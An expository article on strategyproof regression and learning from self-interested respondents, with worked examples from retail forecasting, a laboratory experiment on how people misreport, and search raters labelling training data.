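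Dekel and colleagues also prove a converse for losses that grow quickly. It applies under these conditions:

- The loss is a strictly convex, increasing function of the size of the error, and its slope grows without limit. The error raised to any power above 1 qualifies, including squared error.
- The class of curves is convex and contains at least two curves.
- The class cannot fit every combination of values that it could fit one at a time. A line can fit any two stores with different floor areas exactly, so neither manager has a reason to lie, but it cannot do this for five stores.

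There are then true values for which somebody gains by lying. If, for each true value, some curve in the class passes through it, then every respondent whose true value the fitted curve misses can gain by lying. Suppose the curve passes above a manager's true number. As she lowers her report, its pull on the curve grows without limit, so eventually the curve moves down. If a very low report would move it below her true number, a less extreme one will bring it exactly there, because the curve moves continuously with her report.

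The theorem does not cover strictly convex losses whose slope stays bounded, such as ln(1 + eʳ) for an error of size *r*, but people can still gain by misreporting under these losses. When a constant is fitted to two people's reports, any strictly convex loss gives the midpoint, as squared error does. If one person reports 0, someone whose true value is 2 can therefore move the fit from 1 to 2 by reporting 4.

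A loss function that resists outliers can still reward lying. Statisticians often use the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, to limit the influence of any single report. If it becomes linear at an error of 3, it treats the reports 4 and 0 exactly as squared error does, so the same lie works.

Most standard methods have this weakness. *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression* (2020) lists ordinary least squares, ridge regression, the lasso and the elastic net among the popular methods that are not strategyproof. The last three add a penalty for large coefficients to the squared error, but a report still has more influence the farther it is from the curve.

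### Weights, penalties and quantiles

Penalties are compatible with honesty if the designer combines them with absolute error. Chen and colleagues extend the theorem to rules that minimise

Σᵢ wᵢ |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| + h(f),

where yᵢ is respondent *i*'s report, f(xᵢ) is the fitted value at their point, wᵢ is a weight and h is any convex penalty on the curve. The proof barely changes. Each weight multiplies two equal changes, and the penalty is the same whether people lie or not, so it cancels out. A chain could therefore give its large stores more weight, or penalise lines that differ too much from last year's, without giving anyone a reason to lie. Finite phantoms are penalties of this kind. Putting four of them at 5 is the same as adding 4|c − 5| to the total absolute error of a constant c.

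The weights must not depend on the reports, as Huang and colleagues stress in restating the theorem. This rules out some common ways of cleaning data. Suppose a chain takes the median of its managers' reports, which are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, discards any report more than 5 away from it, and then takes the median again, using the lower of two middle values. It discards the 10 and ends up with 2. If the manager who reported 10 reports 8 instead, the chain keeps her report and ends up with 3, which she prefers.

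Quantile regression is a more confusing case. It fits a curve with roughly a chosen share *q* of the points below it. A chain that loses more from empty shelves than from leftovers might choose *q* = 0.8. Each unit of error costs *q* if the report is above the curve and 1 − *q* if it is below. Chen and colleagues state that this method is not strategyproof for lines, and they give an example with 20 points and *q* = 0.4. But their own theorem implies that it is strategyproof, because the quantile loss is equal to

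½|y − f(x)| + (q − ½)(y − f(x)).

When the designer sums this over all respondents, the reports in the second term contribute an amount that does not depend on the curve. The rest of that term is linear in the curve and involves only public features, so it is a convex penalty. Quantile regression is therefore absolute-error regression with a convex penalty, and it is group strategyproof with a fixed tie-breaking rule.

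The numbers in the example lead to the same conclusion. The best line for *q* = 0.4 passes through the points (23.0, 6.6) and (71.2, 33.2). For the respondent who supposedly gains by lying, its fitted value is about 1.6, while his true value is 7.4. He is above the line whether he reports 7.4 or 2,000, so the lie does not move the line.

### Resistant lines and planes

Statisticians developed another family of honest rules to limit the effect of outliers. To fit a *resistant line*, the designer uses only the features to pick a group of points on the left and another on the right, then chooses the line for which the median *residual*, the report minus the fitted value, is zero in both groups. In John Tukey's version, each group contains a third of the points. With nine stores, the line typically passes through one of the three smallest and one of the three largest, and each of these groups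 has one store above the line and one below it.

Chen and colleagues give a short proof that such rules are group strategyproof. Suppose some managers lie and the line changes. The old and new lines cross at most once, and the groups do not overlap horizontally, so at least one group is entirely on one side of the crossing. Say this is the left group and the new line is higher than the old one for all its members. When the liars reported honestly, at least half of the group's reports were on or below the old line. If none of those reports had changed, they would all be strictly below the new line, and the group's median residual would be negative instead of zero. So at least one of the managers who made those reports lied. The old line was at or above this manager's true number, and the new line is higher, so the manager is worse off.

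The proof also works for other percentiles. For example, the designer could make the second-smallest residual on the left and the largest residual on the right equal zero. In a laboratory experiment, *Strategic behavior in regressions* (2014) found serious bias under least squares but none under the resistant line.

In *Strategy-Proof Estimations for Simple Regression* (2003, published in a journal in 2004), Perote Peña and Perote Peña had already proposed a broader family of methods that includes the resistant line. Their method also starts from two groups, S and S′. For each point in S, the designer measures the clockwise angle from the vertical to every point in S′ and takes the median. The designer then takes the median of these medians and draws the line through the two points that produced it. They claimed that the method was strategyproof if S was part of S′ or if the groups shared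 no members.

Chen and colleagues found a mistake in the proof and a counterexample for each condition. In one counterexample, S consists of the points (1, 0), (3, 1) and (5, 1.9), and S′ consists of (0, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 3). Honest reports produce the flat line *y* = 1, so the respondent at *x* = 4, whose true value is 3, has an error of 2. If she reports 1.8 instead, the method produces the line *y* = 0.1*x* + 1.4, which raises her fitted value to 1.8 and reduces her error to 1.2.

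She raises the line by lowering her report, which is possible because the groups are interleaved. A lower report reduces the slope of the line to her point from any point on her left, but increases it from points on her right, such as (5, 1.9), where the slope goes from −1.1 to 0.1. If the groups lie on opposite sides of a vertical line, a lower report always tilts the line in the same direction.

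Chen and colleagues show that the method is group strategyproof if the two groups are identical, if a vertical line separates them, or if they share no members and one contains a single person. They also show that in each case the method gives the same result as a resistant line, provided the designer chooses suitable groups and percentiles.

With *d* features, the designer needs *d* + 1 groups. To forecast demand from floor area and local population, for example, the designer fits a plane using three groups. If the stores are plotted by these two features, a straight line must be able to separate each group from the other two. This is possible when the groups sit at the corners of a triangle, but not when they lie in a row. Chen and colleagues prove that if the groups can be separated this way, exactly one plane makes the chosen percentile of the residuals zero in every group. They call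 rules that fit this way *generalised resistant hyperplane* mechanisms.

The proof of honesty carries over from the resistant line. Two different planes intersect in at most one line. On the plot of the features, this line must miss at least one of the three groups, and in that group one plane is higher for everybody. Chen and colleagues could not settle whether, with two or more features, the designer can always find suitable groups that each contain a reasonable share of the respondents. If the groups have to be small, the rule leaves out most of the answers.

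All the strategyproof regression rules described so far are also group strategyproof. Every strategyproof rule for fitting a constant has this property, but some rules for fitting a line don't. Suppose there are two respondents, and the designer gives each the other's report as a fitted value. Neither can change their own fitted value, so neither gains by lying alone, but if they swap answers, both get exactly what they want. Chen and colleagues construct similar rules for more people, though these make poor estimators. Moulin found a simple description of every strategyproof rule for constants, but nobody has yet found one for regression, and Huang and colleagues still listed this as an open question in September 2026.

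### When the assumptions fail

These guarantees require that respondents cannot misstate their features. In the five-store example, the manager who needs 10 gets only 5 because her store has a floor area of 5. If she reported her demand honestly but could claim an area of 10, all five points would lie on the line *y* = *x*, and she would get 10. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) distinguishes research on private labels from strategic classification, where people alter their features instead. A designer who relies on absolute error should therefore use features that respondents do not control, such as floor area from the chain's own records, rather than a manager's estimate of local competition.

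The assumption about preferences is more doubtful, even in the example researchers usually cite. Zara's managers asked for more than they needed when they expected a shortage. If the warehouse can fill only half of each forecast, a manager who needs 2 wants a forecast of 4. Her preferences may still be single-peaked, but the peak is at 4, so under an absolute-error rule her best report is 4. She has no reason to misstate the forecast she wants, but the chain wanted to know how much she needs. A manager who always wants more stock has no finite peak. If the stores need 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, such a manager at the second store can raise the median from 3 to 4 by reporting 100. Dekel and colleagues quote an account of Zara's system that suggests paying managers for accurate forecasts, which would change what the managers want rather than how the chain fits the model.

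The designer may also know more about preferences than the theorems assume. Moulin's result covers all single-peaked preferences, including those of people who would much rather get too much than too little. *On strategy-proofness and symmetric single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2011) shows that additional rules, which are generalised medians with certain jumps, become strategyproof if people care only about how far the outcome is from their peak.

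Respondents may care about other people's fitted values as well as their own. When stock is short, for example, a store manager benefits if the forecasts for other stores are low. If the line is fitted by minimizing absolute error, a manager can't improve their own store's forecast by lying, but they might accept a slightly worse one if the lie lowers the forecasts for other stores.

Finally, each person must supply only one point. When people label several points each and care about their average error, they can sometimes gain by lying under absolute error, even if the fit is a constant. The designer also has to know who is answering. The manager who needs 10 could raise the median from 3 to 4 by submitting two extra reports of 10 under false names.

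## Accuracy lost to honest rules and to dishonest answers

A retail chain that fits a line to its managers' reports can lose accuracy in two ways. If it uses a strategyproof rule, the managers answer honestly, but the line is not the closest possible fit to their answers. Least squares gives the closest fit to the reports, which the managers may have distorted. In both cases, the approximation ratio is the line's total squared error on the true values divided by the smallest possible total.

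If three people have true values of 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 1/3 and its total squared error is 2/3, the smallest possible. The median is 0 and its total squared error is 1, which is 1.5 times as large. With 101 people, 50 with a true value of 1 and the rest with 0, this ratio is 1.98. The median's ratio never exceeds 2, and no other deterministic strategyproof rule for fitting a constant has a better worst case.

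### What an honest rule costs

For lines, Chen and colleagues proved in 2018 that every strategyproof rule has a ratio of at least 2 for some sets of features. They also proved that minimising total absolute error has a ratio of at most n, the number of people, leaving a wide gap between the two bounds.

Their proof of the lower bound uses several stores with similar floor areas, all with a true value of 0, and one much larger store with a true value of Y. They choose the large store's floor area so that least squares gives it a fitted value of Y/2, with a minimum total squared error of Y²/2. Under any strategyproof rule, the large store's fitted value is the median of its report and two bounds that do not depend on the report. If the upper bound *h* is positive, let Y equal *h*. The line then passes through the large store's point, and any such line has a total squared error of at least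 *h*², twice the minimum. If *h* is zero or negative, let Y equal 1. The large store's fitted value is then at most 0, so this store alone adds at least 1 to the total squared error, which is again at least twice the minimum of 1/2.

The upper bound of n is weak, but minimizing absolute error can come close to it. Suppose a chain sends each store a fixed quantity per unit of floor area. Ten small stores each have an area of 1 and need 2, and one large store has an area of 9 and needs 9. At a rate of 2, the small stores get what they need and the large one gets 18, so the total absolute error is 9. At a rate of 1, the large store gets what it needs and each small store is 1 short, so the total is 10. To minimize total absolute error, the chain chooses a rate of 2, which has a squared error of 81. Least squares would give a rate of about 1.11, with a squared error of 8.9. The ratio of the squared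 errors is 9.1 with only eleven stores, and similar examples with more stores have ratios close to n.

### Weighting people by leverage

In September 2026 Huang and colleagues proved that the best possible worst-case ratio is d + 1, where d is the number of coefficients including the intercept. A line has two coefficients, so its ratio is 3. With ten coefficients and a million respondents, the guaranteed ratio improves from a million to 11.

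Their rule still minimises absolute error, but it gives people different weights. A person's *leverage*, τᵢ, is the amount by which their own least-squares fitted value rises when their report rises by 1. The designer minimises

Σᵢ √τᵢ |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|,

with a fixed tie-break. Leverage depends only on the public features, so these weights give nobody a reason to lie. For a constant, everyone's leverage is 1/n, and the rule returns the median.

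In the eleven-store example, the large store's leverage is 81/91 and each small store's is 1/91. Weighting by the square roots of these makes a unit of error at the large store count nine times as much as a unit at a small one. The weighted errors now favour a rate of 1 by 81 to 10. The squared error falls from 81 to 10, and its ratio to the smallest possible squared error falls from 9.1 to 1.12.

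The improvement is often smaller. Suppose five stores have floor areas of 1 to 5 and need 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 respectively. Ordinary absolute error chooses the line *y* = *x*, which has a total squared error of 25. The weighted rule chooses the line through the first and last stores, which has a total of 21.9, and the least squares line has a total of 10. The weights also make the rule more vulnerable to honest mistakes by unusual stores. If the large store in the eleven-store example needed 18 but its manager accidentally typed 9, every small store would get half of what it needs.

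To prove the d + 1 bound, let S be the smallest possible total squared error, and let D be the distance between the honest rule's fitted values and the least-squares fitted values, meaning the square root of the sum of their squared differences.

1. The least-squares errors are perpendicular to every change in the fitted values that the model allows, since otherwise some change would reduce the total. By Pythagoras' theorem, the honest rule's total squared error is S + D².
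2. Starting from the honest rule's fit, least squares would correct the errors by moving the fitted values a distance D. An error of size *e* for person *i* contributes a move of length √τᵢ × *e*. D is therefore at most the sum of these lengths, which is the weighted absolute error.
3. The honest rule minimises the weighted absolute error, so its value is no greater than the weighted absolute error of the least-squares fit.
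4. The leverages add up to d. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weighted absolute error of the least-squares fit is at most √d × √S.
5. So D² is at most dS, and the total squared error is at most (d + 1)S.

Huang and colleagues proposed the weights, and ChatGPT derived the bound.

The proof that no strategyproof rule does better in general uses d + 1 people whose features force the fitted values to add up to zero. If the true values add up to *t*, the errors must add up to *t* under every model. Least squares gives each person an error of t/(d + 1), for a total squared error of t²/(d + 1). A strategyproof rule cannot always spread the error this way, and in the worst case it does no better than fitting d people exactly and leaving the last one with the whole error, for a total of t².

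A ratio of 11 allows up to 11 times the smallest possible error, which is still small if a model with ten coefficients fits the true values almost perfectly. The guarantee is less useful when the model fits poorly or has thousands of coefficients.

### What a lottery can save

Choosing at random among strategyproof rules does not improve the worst case. A lottery under which honesty is best only on average can improve it, but this depends on how people feel about large errors.

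For a constant, the best lottery returns the mean with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns the report of a randomly chosen person. Its expected squared error is always 1.5 times the minimum. Suppose the true values are 0, 0 and 1, and the third person considers reporting 1.5. With probability 1/2 the lottery returns the mean, and her error falls from 2/3 to 1/2. With probability 1/6 it picks her own report, and her error rises from 0 to 1/2. The expected gain and loss are both 1/12, so she has no reason to lie.

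If her loss is squared error instead, the same lie reduces her expected loss from 0.56 to 0.50. A small error in her own report now adds very little to her loss, while moving the mean towards her value still reduces it noticeably.

With more coefficients, Huang and colleagues pick a random group of people, favouring groups with varied features, and fit the group's reports exactly. Among the models that do this, they choose the one with the smallest squared error over everybody. Fitting more people exactly discourages lying but makes the model less accurate. With *d* coefficients and a group of *b* members, the ratio is at most (d + 1)/(d − b + 1). For ten coefficients, this bound is 1 when the group is empty and the method is ordinary least squares, and 11 when the group has ten members.

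A respondent who exaggerates loses if the group includes them, and may gain if it does not. When people mind absolute error, these effects balance if the group is half as large as the number of coefficients. With ten coefficients, the designer therefore picks five people, and the ratio is 11/6, or about 1.83. The best possible worst-case ratios are:

| Type of rule | What respondents mind | One coefficient | Two coefficients | Ten coefficients |
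|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, or a lottery over strategyproof rules | Any distance from their true value | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Lottery that is honest on average | Absolute error | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.83 |
| Lottery that is honest on average | Squared error | 2 | 3 | 11 |

Huang and colleagues prove that squared error is the only power of the error for which a lottery cannot help. The lotteries require that the designer place no restrictions on the coefficients. The designer must also know how much people mind errors of different sizes, and rarely does. If a retail chain assumes that its managers mind absolute error, but a large shortage hurts a store disproportionately, the lottery may reward the lies it was supposed to prevent. The leverage-weighted rule avoids this problem because it requires only single-peaked preferences.

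### Using outside advice

The designer may also know something about the answers in advance, such as a warehouse's own rough estimates of demand. *Strategyproof Learning with Advice* (Balkanski and Zhu, 2024) studies rules that use such an estimate but do not rely on it completely.

They measure accuracy by absolute error, so their ratios are not comparable with the ones above. Each person can also supply several values and cares about the average error on them. In that setting, the best ratio for a deterministic strategyproof rule that fits a constant is 3. Their rule replaces each person's values with that person's median, adds copies of the advice, which behave like phantoms, and takes the median of everything.

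The designer chooses a number γ between 0 and 2, with a lower γ for more trusted advice. For every 100 values, the rule adds 100 × (2 − γ)/(2 + γ) copies. The ratio is at most 1 + γ if the advice is exactly right, and at most 1 + 4/γ however wrong it is. With γ = 2, the rule adds no copies, and the ratio is at most 3 either way. With γ = 0.5, it adds 60 copies, and the ratio is at most 1.5 if the advice is exactly right but can reach 9 if it is wrong.

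Balkanski and Zhu prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule offers a better trade-off for constants, apart from a term that shrinks as the number of people grows. Their rule also works for lines through the origin. A chain with good sales records could gain a lot from the rule, but the advice must not come from the managers' current reports, because managers could then influence the advice by lying.

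### Least squares when everyone lies

Least squares has a ratio of 1 if people are honest. If they lie, its ratio depends on what they report. Their reports are hard to predict if they can be any number, because people may keep exaggerating in response to each other.

In *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression*, Hossain and Shah limit true values and reports to a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a designer takes the mean of three reports, and the respondents' ideal results are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Honest reports would give 0.533. The first person wants a lower result and reports 0, which brings it to 0.467. The third wants a higher one and reports 1, which brings it to 0.5. This is the second person's ideal result, so she has no reason to change her honest report of 0.5. The other two still want to move the result, but their reports are already at the ends of the scale. Nobody can gain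 by changing their report, so this is an equilibrium.

The lies nearly cancel out here, giving a total squared error of 0.250, compared with 0.247 for honest reports. They also produce the same result as a strategyproof rule that takes the median of the three ideals and four phantoms at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If the second person's ideal were 0.4, she would report 0.2 and the result would be 0.4, which is also the median. If her ideal were 0.25, she would report 0, but the result could not fall below 1/3, which is again the median.

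Hossain and Shah extend this to lines and to models with more features. In equilibrium, each respondent either gets exactly the fitted value they want, or has reported 0 or 1 and would report a more extreme value if allowed. An equilibrium always exists. There may be several sets of equilibrium reports, but they all lead to the same line.

Suppose two equilibria under least squares led to different lines, and consider a manager whose fitted value is higher in the second.

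- If this value is above her ideal, she must be reporting 0 in the second equilibrium.
- If it is not above her ideal, her value in the first equilibrium was too low, so she must have been reporting 1 there.

Either way, her report is no higher in the second equilibrium than in the first. By the same argument, a manager whose fitted value falls does not lower her report. But when reports change, least squares moves the fitted values in the same direction overall, so the line could not have changed in this way.

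The link with strategyproof rules also holds for lines. If one manager raises her report from 0 to 1 while the others keep their ideals but adjust their reports in response, her fitted value can reach anything between two limits, which do not depend on her own ideal. In equilibrium she gets the value in this range closest to her ideal. A designer could therefore ask for honest answers, work out the equilibrium and return its line, and nobody would have a reason to lie. For lines there is no known formula for this equilibrium. Hossain and Shah find it by letting simulated respondents revise their reports in turn, which usually works quickly but in some cases never finishes.

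Gaming leads to the same outcome as an honest rule, but that rule may be a bad one. Suppose nine people have an ideal of 1 and one person has an ideal of 0.9. If that person reports 0 and the rest report 1, the mean is 0.9. The total squared error is then 0.09, ten times the minimum of 0.009. The median would be 1, with a total squared error of 0.01. Hossain and Shah show that the mean's worst-case ratio of error to the minimum grows in proportion to the number of people, even if only one of them is strategic, whereas the median's is at most 2.

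For lines, the ratio of the total squared error in equilibrium to the minimum has no upper limit. In one example, four people have features of 0, 0.45, 0.55 and 1, and true values of about 0, 0.455, 0.545 and 1. These points lie almost exactly on a line. In equilibrium, the two people in the middle report 1 and 0, which flattens the line until it passes through both of their true points. The people at the ends each get a value that is wrong by 0.054, and the total squared error is 101 times the minimum. If the middle features are 0.495 and 0.505 instead, the ratio is about 10,000.

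However, the errors shrink as this ratio grows. In the second version, the largest error is only about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio grows so large because honest reports would have produced an almost perfect fit. The example shows that least squares has no worst-case bound on the ratio, but it does not show that lying makes the predictions useless. For the same four people, the leverage-weighted rule has a ratio of at most 3.

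Hossain and Shah also tested two sets of housing data and ran simulations, which by default had 100 people and six features. In one experiment, the squared error rose by 27% when a tenth of the people were strategic and doubled when everyone was. In another, the effect was milder, and least squares beat the strategyproof absolute-error rule when few people were strategic. In simulations where everyone was strategic, absolute error did at least as well on average as every other loss they tried did at equilibrium. The best choice of rule therefore depends partly on how many respondents are likely to lie.

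### The Valencia experiment

The equilibrium analysis assumes that people know what everyone else wants and have worked out how to respond. Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz ran a test at the University of Valencia to see how people actually behave, and described the results in a 2012 working paper, *Strategic behavior in regressions*.

Ninety-six students played 48 rounds in groups of eight. In each round, the members of a group had incomes of 2, 4, 6, up to 16. Each student had a private "contribution", equal to their income plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2. They reported a contribution between 0 and 24, and the computer fitted a line to the eight reports. It used least squares for half the students and the resistant line, which is strategyproof, for the other half. A student earned 5 points minus the distance between their true contribution and the fitted one, or nothing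 if the distance was more than 5.

Students misreported under both methods, but more under least squares:

| | Least squares | Resistant line |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between report and truth | 2.79 | 1.32 |
| Average slope (true value 1) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average intercept (true value 0) | 1.45 | −0.10 |
| Average points per round | 2.91 | 3.26 |

Under least squares, the lies did not cancel out, and collecting more answers of the same kind would not remove the resulting bias. The average line gave fitted contributions of 14.3 for a student with an income of 16 and 3.1 for a student with an income of 2. The average distortion rose with income, from 1.92 at the lowest level to 4.23 at the highest. Under the resistant line, the slope and intercept did not differ significantly from their true values.

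The experiment also allows a rough comparison of the two losses. Given how the experimenters drew the contributions, honest students would have earned about 3.6 points per round under least squares. Distorted answers reduced this to 2.91. The resistant line lost less, even though it fits honest answers less closely and the students using it were not fully honest.

The size of this difference is somewhat uncertain. At the experiment's exchange rate, a gap of 0.35 points per round would be worth about €1.70 over 48 rounds, but the average cash payments in the working paper differed by €0.33 (€17.03 and €17.36). The abstract of the journal version of *Strategic behavior in regressions* (2014) states only that students never earned less under the resistant line. The experiment also had only six independent groups for each method.

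The students distorted their answers much less than they would in the equilibrium that Hossain and Shah describe. With random errors, a line will almost never pass through more than two of the eight true points, so in equilibrium at least six students per group would report 0 or 24, and the average distortion would be much larger than the observed 2.79. The observed average fell slightly over the 48 rounds, from about 3.5 at the start to between 2.5 and 3.

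The instructions for least squares also showed participants how lying could benefit them, using an example in which a student with a true contribution of 10 reports 2.3 and raises their earnings from 0.7 to 3.9. Respondents outside a laboratory rarely get such a lesson, so the experiment may overstate how much inexperienced people would lie.

Misreporting under the resistant line stayed at about the same level until the end, perhaps because it usually did not harm the students. A report that stays on the same side of the line does not move it, so a student could exaggerate for many rounds with no visible effect. The method also ignored the students with incomes of 8 and 10 in each round, because they belonged to neither of the two groups that determine the line. Those students misreported by 1.42 and 1.26 on average, about as much as the others. Much of the remaining dishonesty may therefore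 have come from habit or confusion and had no chance of benefiting the student. A strategyproof rule removes the reason to lie, but people still have to notice this, and a designer may need to explain it.

### Zara's store managers

Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. Chen and colleagues write that there is "ample evidence" that many of Zara's managers manipulated their requests. Caro and Gallien, who worked with the company, write only that they believe managers often exaggerated, and they do not measure by how much (*Inventory Management of a Fast-Fashion Retail Network*, 2007).

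In the ordering system they describe, which did not use regression, managers received a weekly list of the items available to their store and sent back the quantities they wanted. The list did not show the warehouse's total stock. When requests exceeded the stock, warehouse staff reduced them by hand. MIT News' *Research collaboration and math model guided intern through 'fast fashion' world* (2006) gives an example in which 300 stores ordered 2,000 pairs of trousers and the warehouse had 1,500. Some of the excess may have been honest error, since managers often could not predict their sales accurately and did not know what other stores needed.

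Zara began to forecast demand with a regression that used past sales and some input from managers, then used an optimisation model to decide what to send to each store. This reduced the influence of each request, but managers still had some reason to exaggerate.

*Zara Uses Operations Research to Reengineer Its Global Distribution Process* (2010) reports a controlled field experiment in which the new process raised sales by an estimated 3–4%. This figure covers the whole change, including better allocation of sizes and stock between stores, so it does not isolate the effect of the managers' exaggeration. The experiment also did not compare least squares with a strategyproof alternative.

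## Search raters who each label many examples

A search company's raters each label many examples and care about the model's errors on all of them, unlike Zara's store managers, who each supplied one number and cared about one fitted value. People whose comparisons train a language model are in the same position as the raters. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, the company draws pairs of a query and a web page, asks raters to score how well they match, and trains one ranking function on all the scores. Each rater's pairs come from the searches that matter to that rater, so an animal lover gets more queries about wildlife. A rater's loss is the function's average error on their own pairs.

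Minimizing total absolute error gives people no reason to lie when each labels one example, but it can give them one when each labels several. Suppose Carla and Dan each score three pairs, with 1 for a good match and 0 for a bad one, and the model must give every pair the same score. Carla's true scores are 1, 1 and 0, and Dan's are 0, 0 and 1. Every score from 0 to 1 gives the same total error, so the tie-breaking rule picks the smallest, 0, and Carla's average error against her true scores is 2/3. If she reports 1, 1 and 1, the model's score becomes 1 and that error falls to 1/3.

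Carla's error on the pair she lied about rises from 0 to 1. This kind of harm deters people with only one point from lying, but Carla accepts it because the lie also removes her errors on the other two pairs.

### Charging raters for other people's errors

VCG payments remove Carla's gain. The company still picks the model with the smallest total loss, but it charges each rater the loss that the other raters report under that model:

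| Carla's report | Fitted score | Her loss | Her charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

She breaks even because both fitted scores are equally good for the two raters together. If her lie had led to a worse model overall, she would have lost the difference.

The usual VCG formula also refunds Carla the smallest loss the others could have had without her, which is 1/3 here. She then pays nothing if she is honest and 1/3 if she lies. The method works for any loss function and any class of models.

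### When the labels are only a sample

The company asks raters about only a few of the searches they care about, which gives them a reason to lie that even payments cannot fully remove. *Algorithms for strategyproof classification* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2012) gives an example with a single rater. She would label most pairs 0, but the three pairs the company draws all deserve a 1. Honest answers would produce a model she dislikes, so she should report three 0s. VCG does not stop her, because it charges raters only for harm to other raters, and there are none. Her lie even gives the company a better model of what she wants. This does not contradict the revelation principle, because the company asked for labels, not for her preferred model.

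The company can still limit how much a rater gains by lying. Dekel and colleagues start with a rule under which no lie reduces the total of a rater's loss on the sample and any payment she makes. Suppose that for every possible model, her average loss on the sample is within ε/2 of her average loss on all the searches she cares about. Then a lie can gain her at most ε, because the sample understates her loss from the model she gets by being honest by at most ε/2, and overstates her loss from the model she gets by lying by at most ε/2.

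For model classes of limited complexity, this condition holds for a given rater with probability at least 1 − δ if she labels on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² pairs. For it to hold for all *n* raters at once, each must label more pairs, but the extra number grows only with log(n)/ε². When the company is choosing between two models and the labels are yes or no, a formula from Meir and colleagues gives the number of labels needed. With about 1,660 labels per rater, there is a 95% chance that none of 100 raters can reduce their error rate by more than 10 percentage points by lying. The same guarantee for 10,000 raters takes about 2,580 labels each. Limiting the possible gain to 5 points for 100 raters takes about 6,640 each.

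These guarantees keep people honest only if they will not lie for a gain smaller than ε. They also depend on the draw, so in the remaining 5% of cases somebody may be able to gain more than ε by lying.

### Objections to payments

Meir and colleagues note that legal or ethical considerations often rule out payments, and that banking and security problems make VCG payments hard to implement online. A search company that already pays its raters could deduct VCG charges from their fees. But VCG measures harm in prediction error, so the company would need to know how much money each rater would give up to avoid a given amount of error. In slides on their paper, Dekel and colleagues add that the charges have no upper limit and that there is no obvious way to ensure that people want to take part.

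Raters can also cheat together, as the two citizens did to get their bridge. Suppose Carla and a friend both have true scores of 1, 1 and 0, and the third rater's scores are all 0. If everyone reports honestly, there are five 0s and four 1s, so the fitted score is 0. Carla and her friend each have a loss of 2/3 and, with the usual refund, pay nothing. If Carla alone reports 1, 1 and 1, the fitted score becomes 1 and her loss falls to 1/3, but she pays 2/3, so she is worse off. If both friends report 1, 1 and 1, each has a loss of 1/3 and pays nothing. Without Carla, the reports would be three 1s and three 0s, which a score of 1 fits as well as any other constant, so her report appears to harm nobody. The same is true of her friend's report.

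### Project-and-fit

Carla gains by reporting the labels that her favourite model would give. Dekel and colleagues therefore propose that the designer make this change for everyone. Their method, *project-and-fit*, has three steps:

1. For each rater, find the model with the smallest absolute error on that rater's labels alone.
2. Replace the rater's labels with this model's predictions.
3. Combine the new labels from all the raters and fit one model to them, again minimising absolute error.

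In the first example, Carla's labels become 1, 1 and 1, and Dan's become 0, 0 and 0. The tie-breaking rule again picks 0. Carla can no longer change this by exaggerating, because the company has already exaggerated her labels for her.

When the model is a constant, the first step finds each rater's median, and the last step takes the median of those medians, weighting each by the rater's number of labels. A rater who lies can move the result only away from their own median, so the method is group strategyproof. It also works for lines through the origin, where the designer chooses only a slope and again takes a weighted median.

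The relabelling makes the model less accurate because it treats a narrow preference like a unanimous one. Suppose 101 raters label 101 pairs each. Fifty-one of them each give 51 zeros and 50 ones, and the other 50 give only ones. Project-and-fit changes all of the first group's labels to zeros and returns the constant 0. Its total absolute error on the true labels is 7,600, which is 2.92 times the error of 2,601 from a constant of 1.

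The ratio never exceeds 3. At least half of the replaced labels are at or below the result. Each of these is its rater's median, so at least half of that rater's true labels are also at or below the result. Therefore at least a quarter of all the true labels are at or below the result, and by the same reasoning at least a quarter are at or above it. If the best constant is higher than the result by *d*, moving up to it reduces the error by at most *d* on three quarters of the labels and increases it by *d* on the other quarter. In the worst case, the error falls to a third.

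No deterministic strategyproof rule without payments has a better worst case. To see why, suppose that two raters have 101 labels each, all 1 for the first rater and all 0 for the second, and that the rule returns 1. Now change 50 of the first rater's true labels to 0. Her favourite constant is still 1, and she can still get it by reporting all ones, so a strategyproof rule must also return 1 for her honest report. But 151 of the 202 true labels are now 0, so the rule's error is 151 when it could have been 51. If the rule had returned 0 at first, the same argument would work with the second rater. A rule might instead return something in between, such as 0.5. Dekel and colleagues handle this case by repeatedly doubling the distance between the two raters' values. They prove that the result must stay within 1/2 of one of the values, and this gap eventually becomes very small relative to the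 distance.

### Why lines are harder

Project-and-fit stops working once the designer has to choose both a slope and an intercept. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, the first rater's true points are (0, 0) and (4, 1), and the second rater's are (1, 1) and (2, 0). Each rater's two points lie on a line, so the relabelling changes nothing. The line with the smallest total absolute error is *y* = *x*/4, which gives the second rater errors of 3/4 and 1/2, or 5/8 on average. If he reports (2, 1) instead of (2, 0), the method returns the flat line *y* = 1. His errors on his true points are then 0 and 1, which lowers his average error to 1/2.

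Choosing a model from a model class is a voting problem, because each rater ranks the models by her loss. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not settle whether another rule would do better, because the raters' possible rankings are restricted. If a rater has a unique favourite model, moving away from it in a straight line always makes the model worse for her.

Border and Jordan showed in 1983 that non-dictatorial strategyproof rules for choosing several numbers at once exist if preferences have this property and are also *separable*. Preferences are separable if how someone ranks the values of one number does not depend on the others. For example, the designer could take the median for each number separately. But raters' preferences over coefficients are not separable. Suppose a rater wants *a* + *b* to be 0. If *a* is −1, she prefers *b* = 1 to *b* = 2, but if *a* is −2, she prefers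 *b* = 2 to *b* = 1.

Border and Jordan also showed that if separability is relaxed slightly, dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules that can return every option. A rule with a finite approximation ratio must be able to return every model, because it has to return any model that fits all the raters perfectly. Dekel and colleagues therefore conjecture that with two or more coefficients and at least three labels per rater, every strategyproof rule that can return every model is a dictatorship. They do not prove it, because Border and Jordan's theorem covers a different set of preferences. A rule that lets people gain by lying under some of those preferences may still be strategyproof for all the preferences that raters can have.

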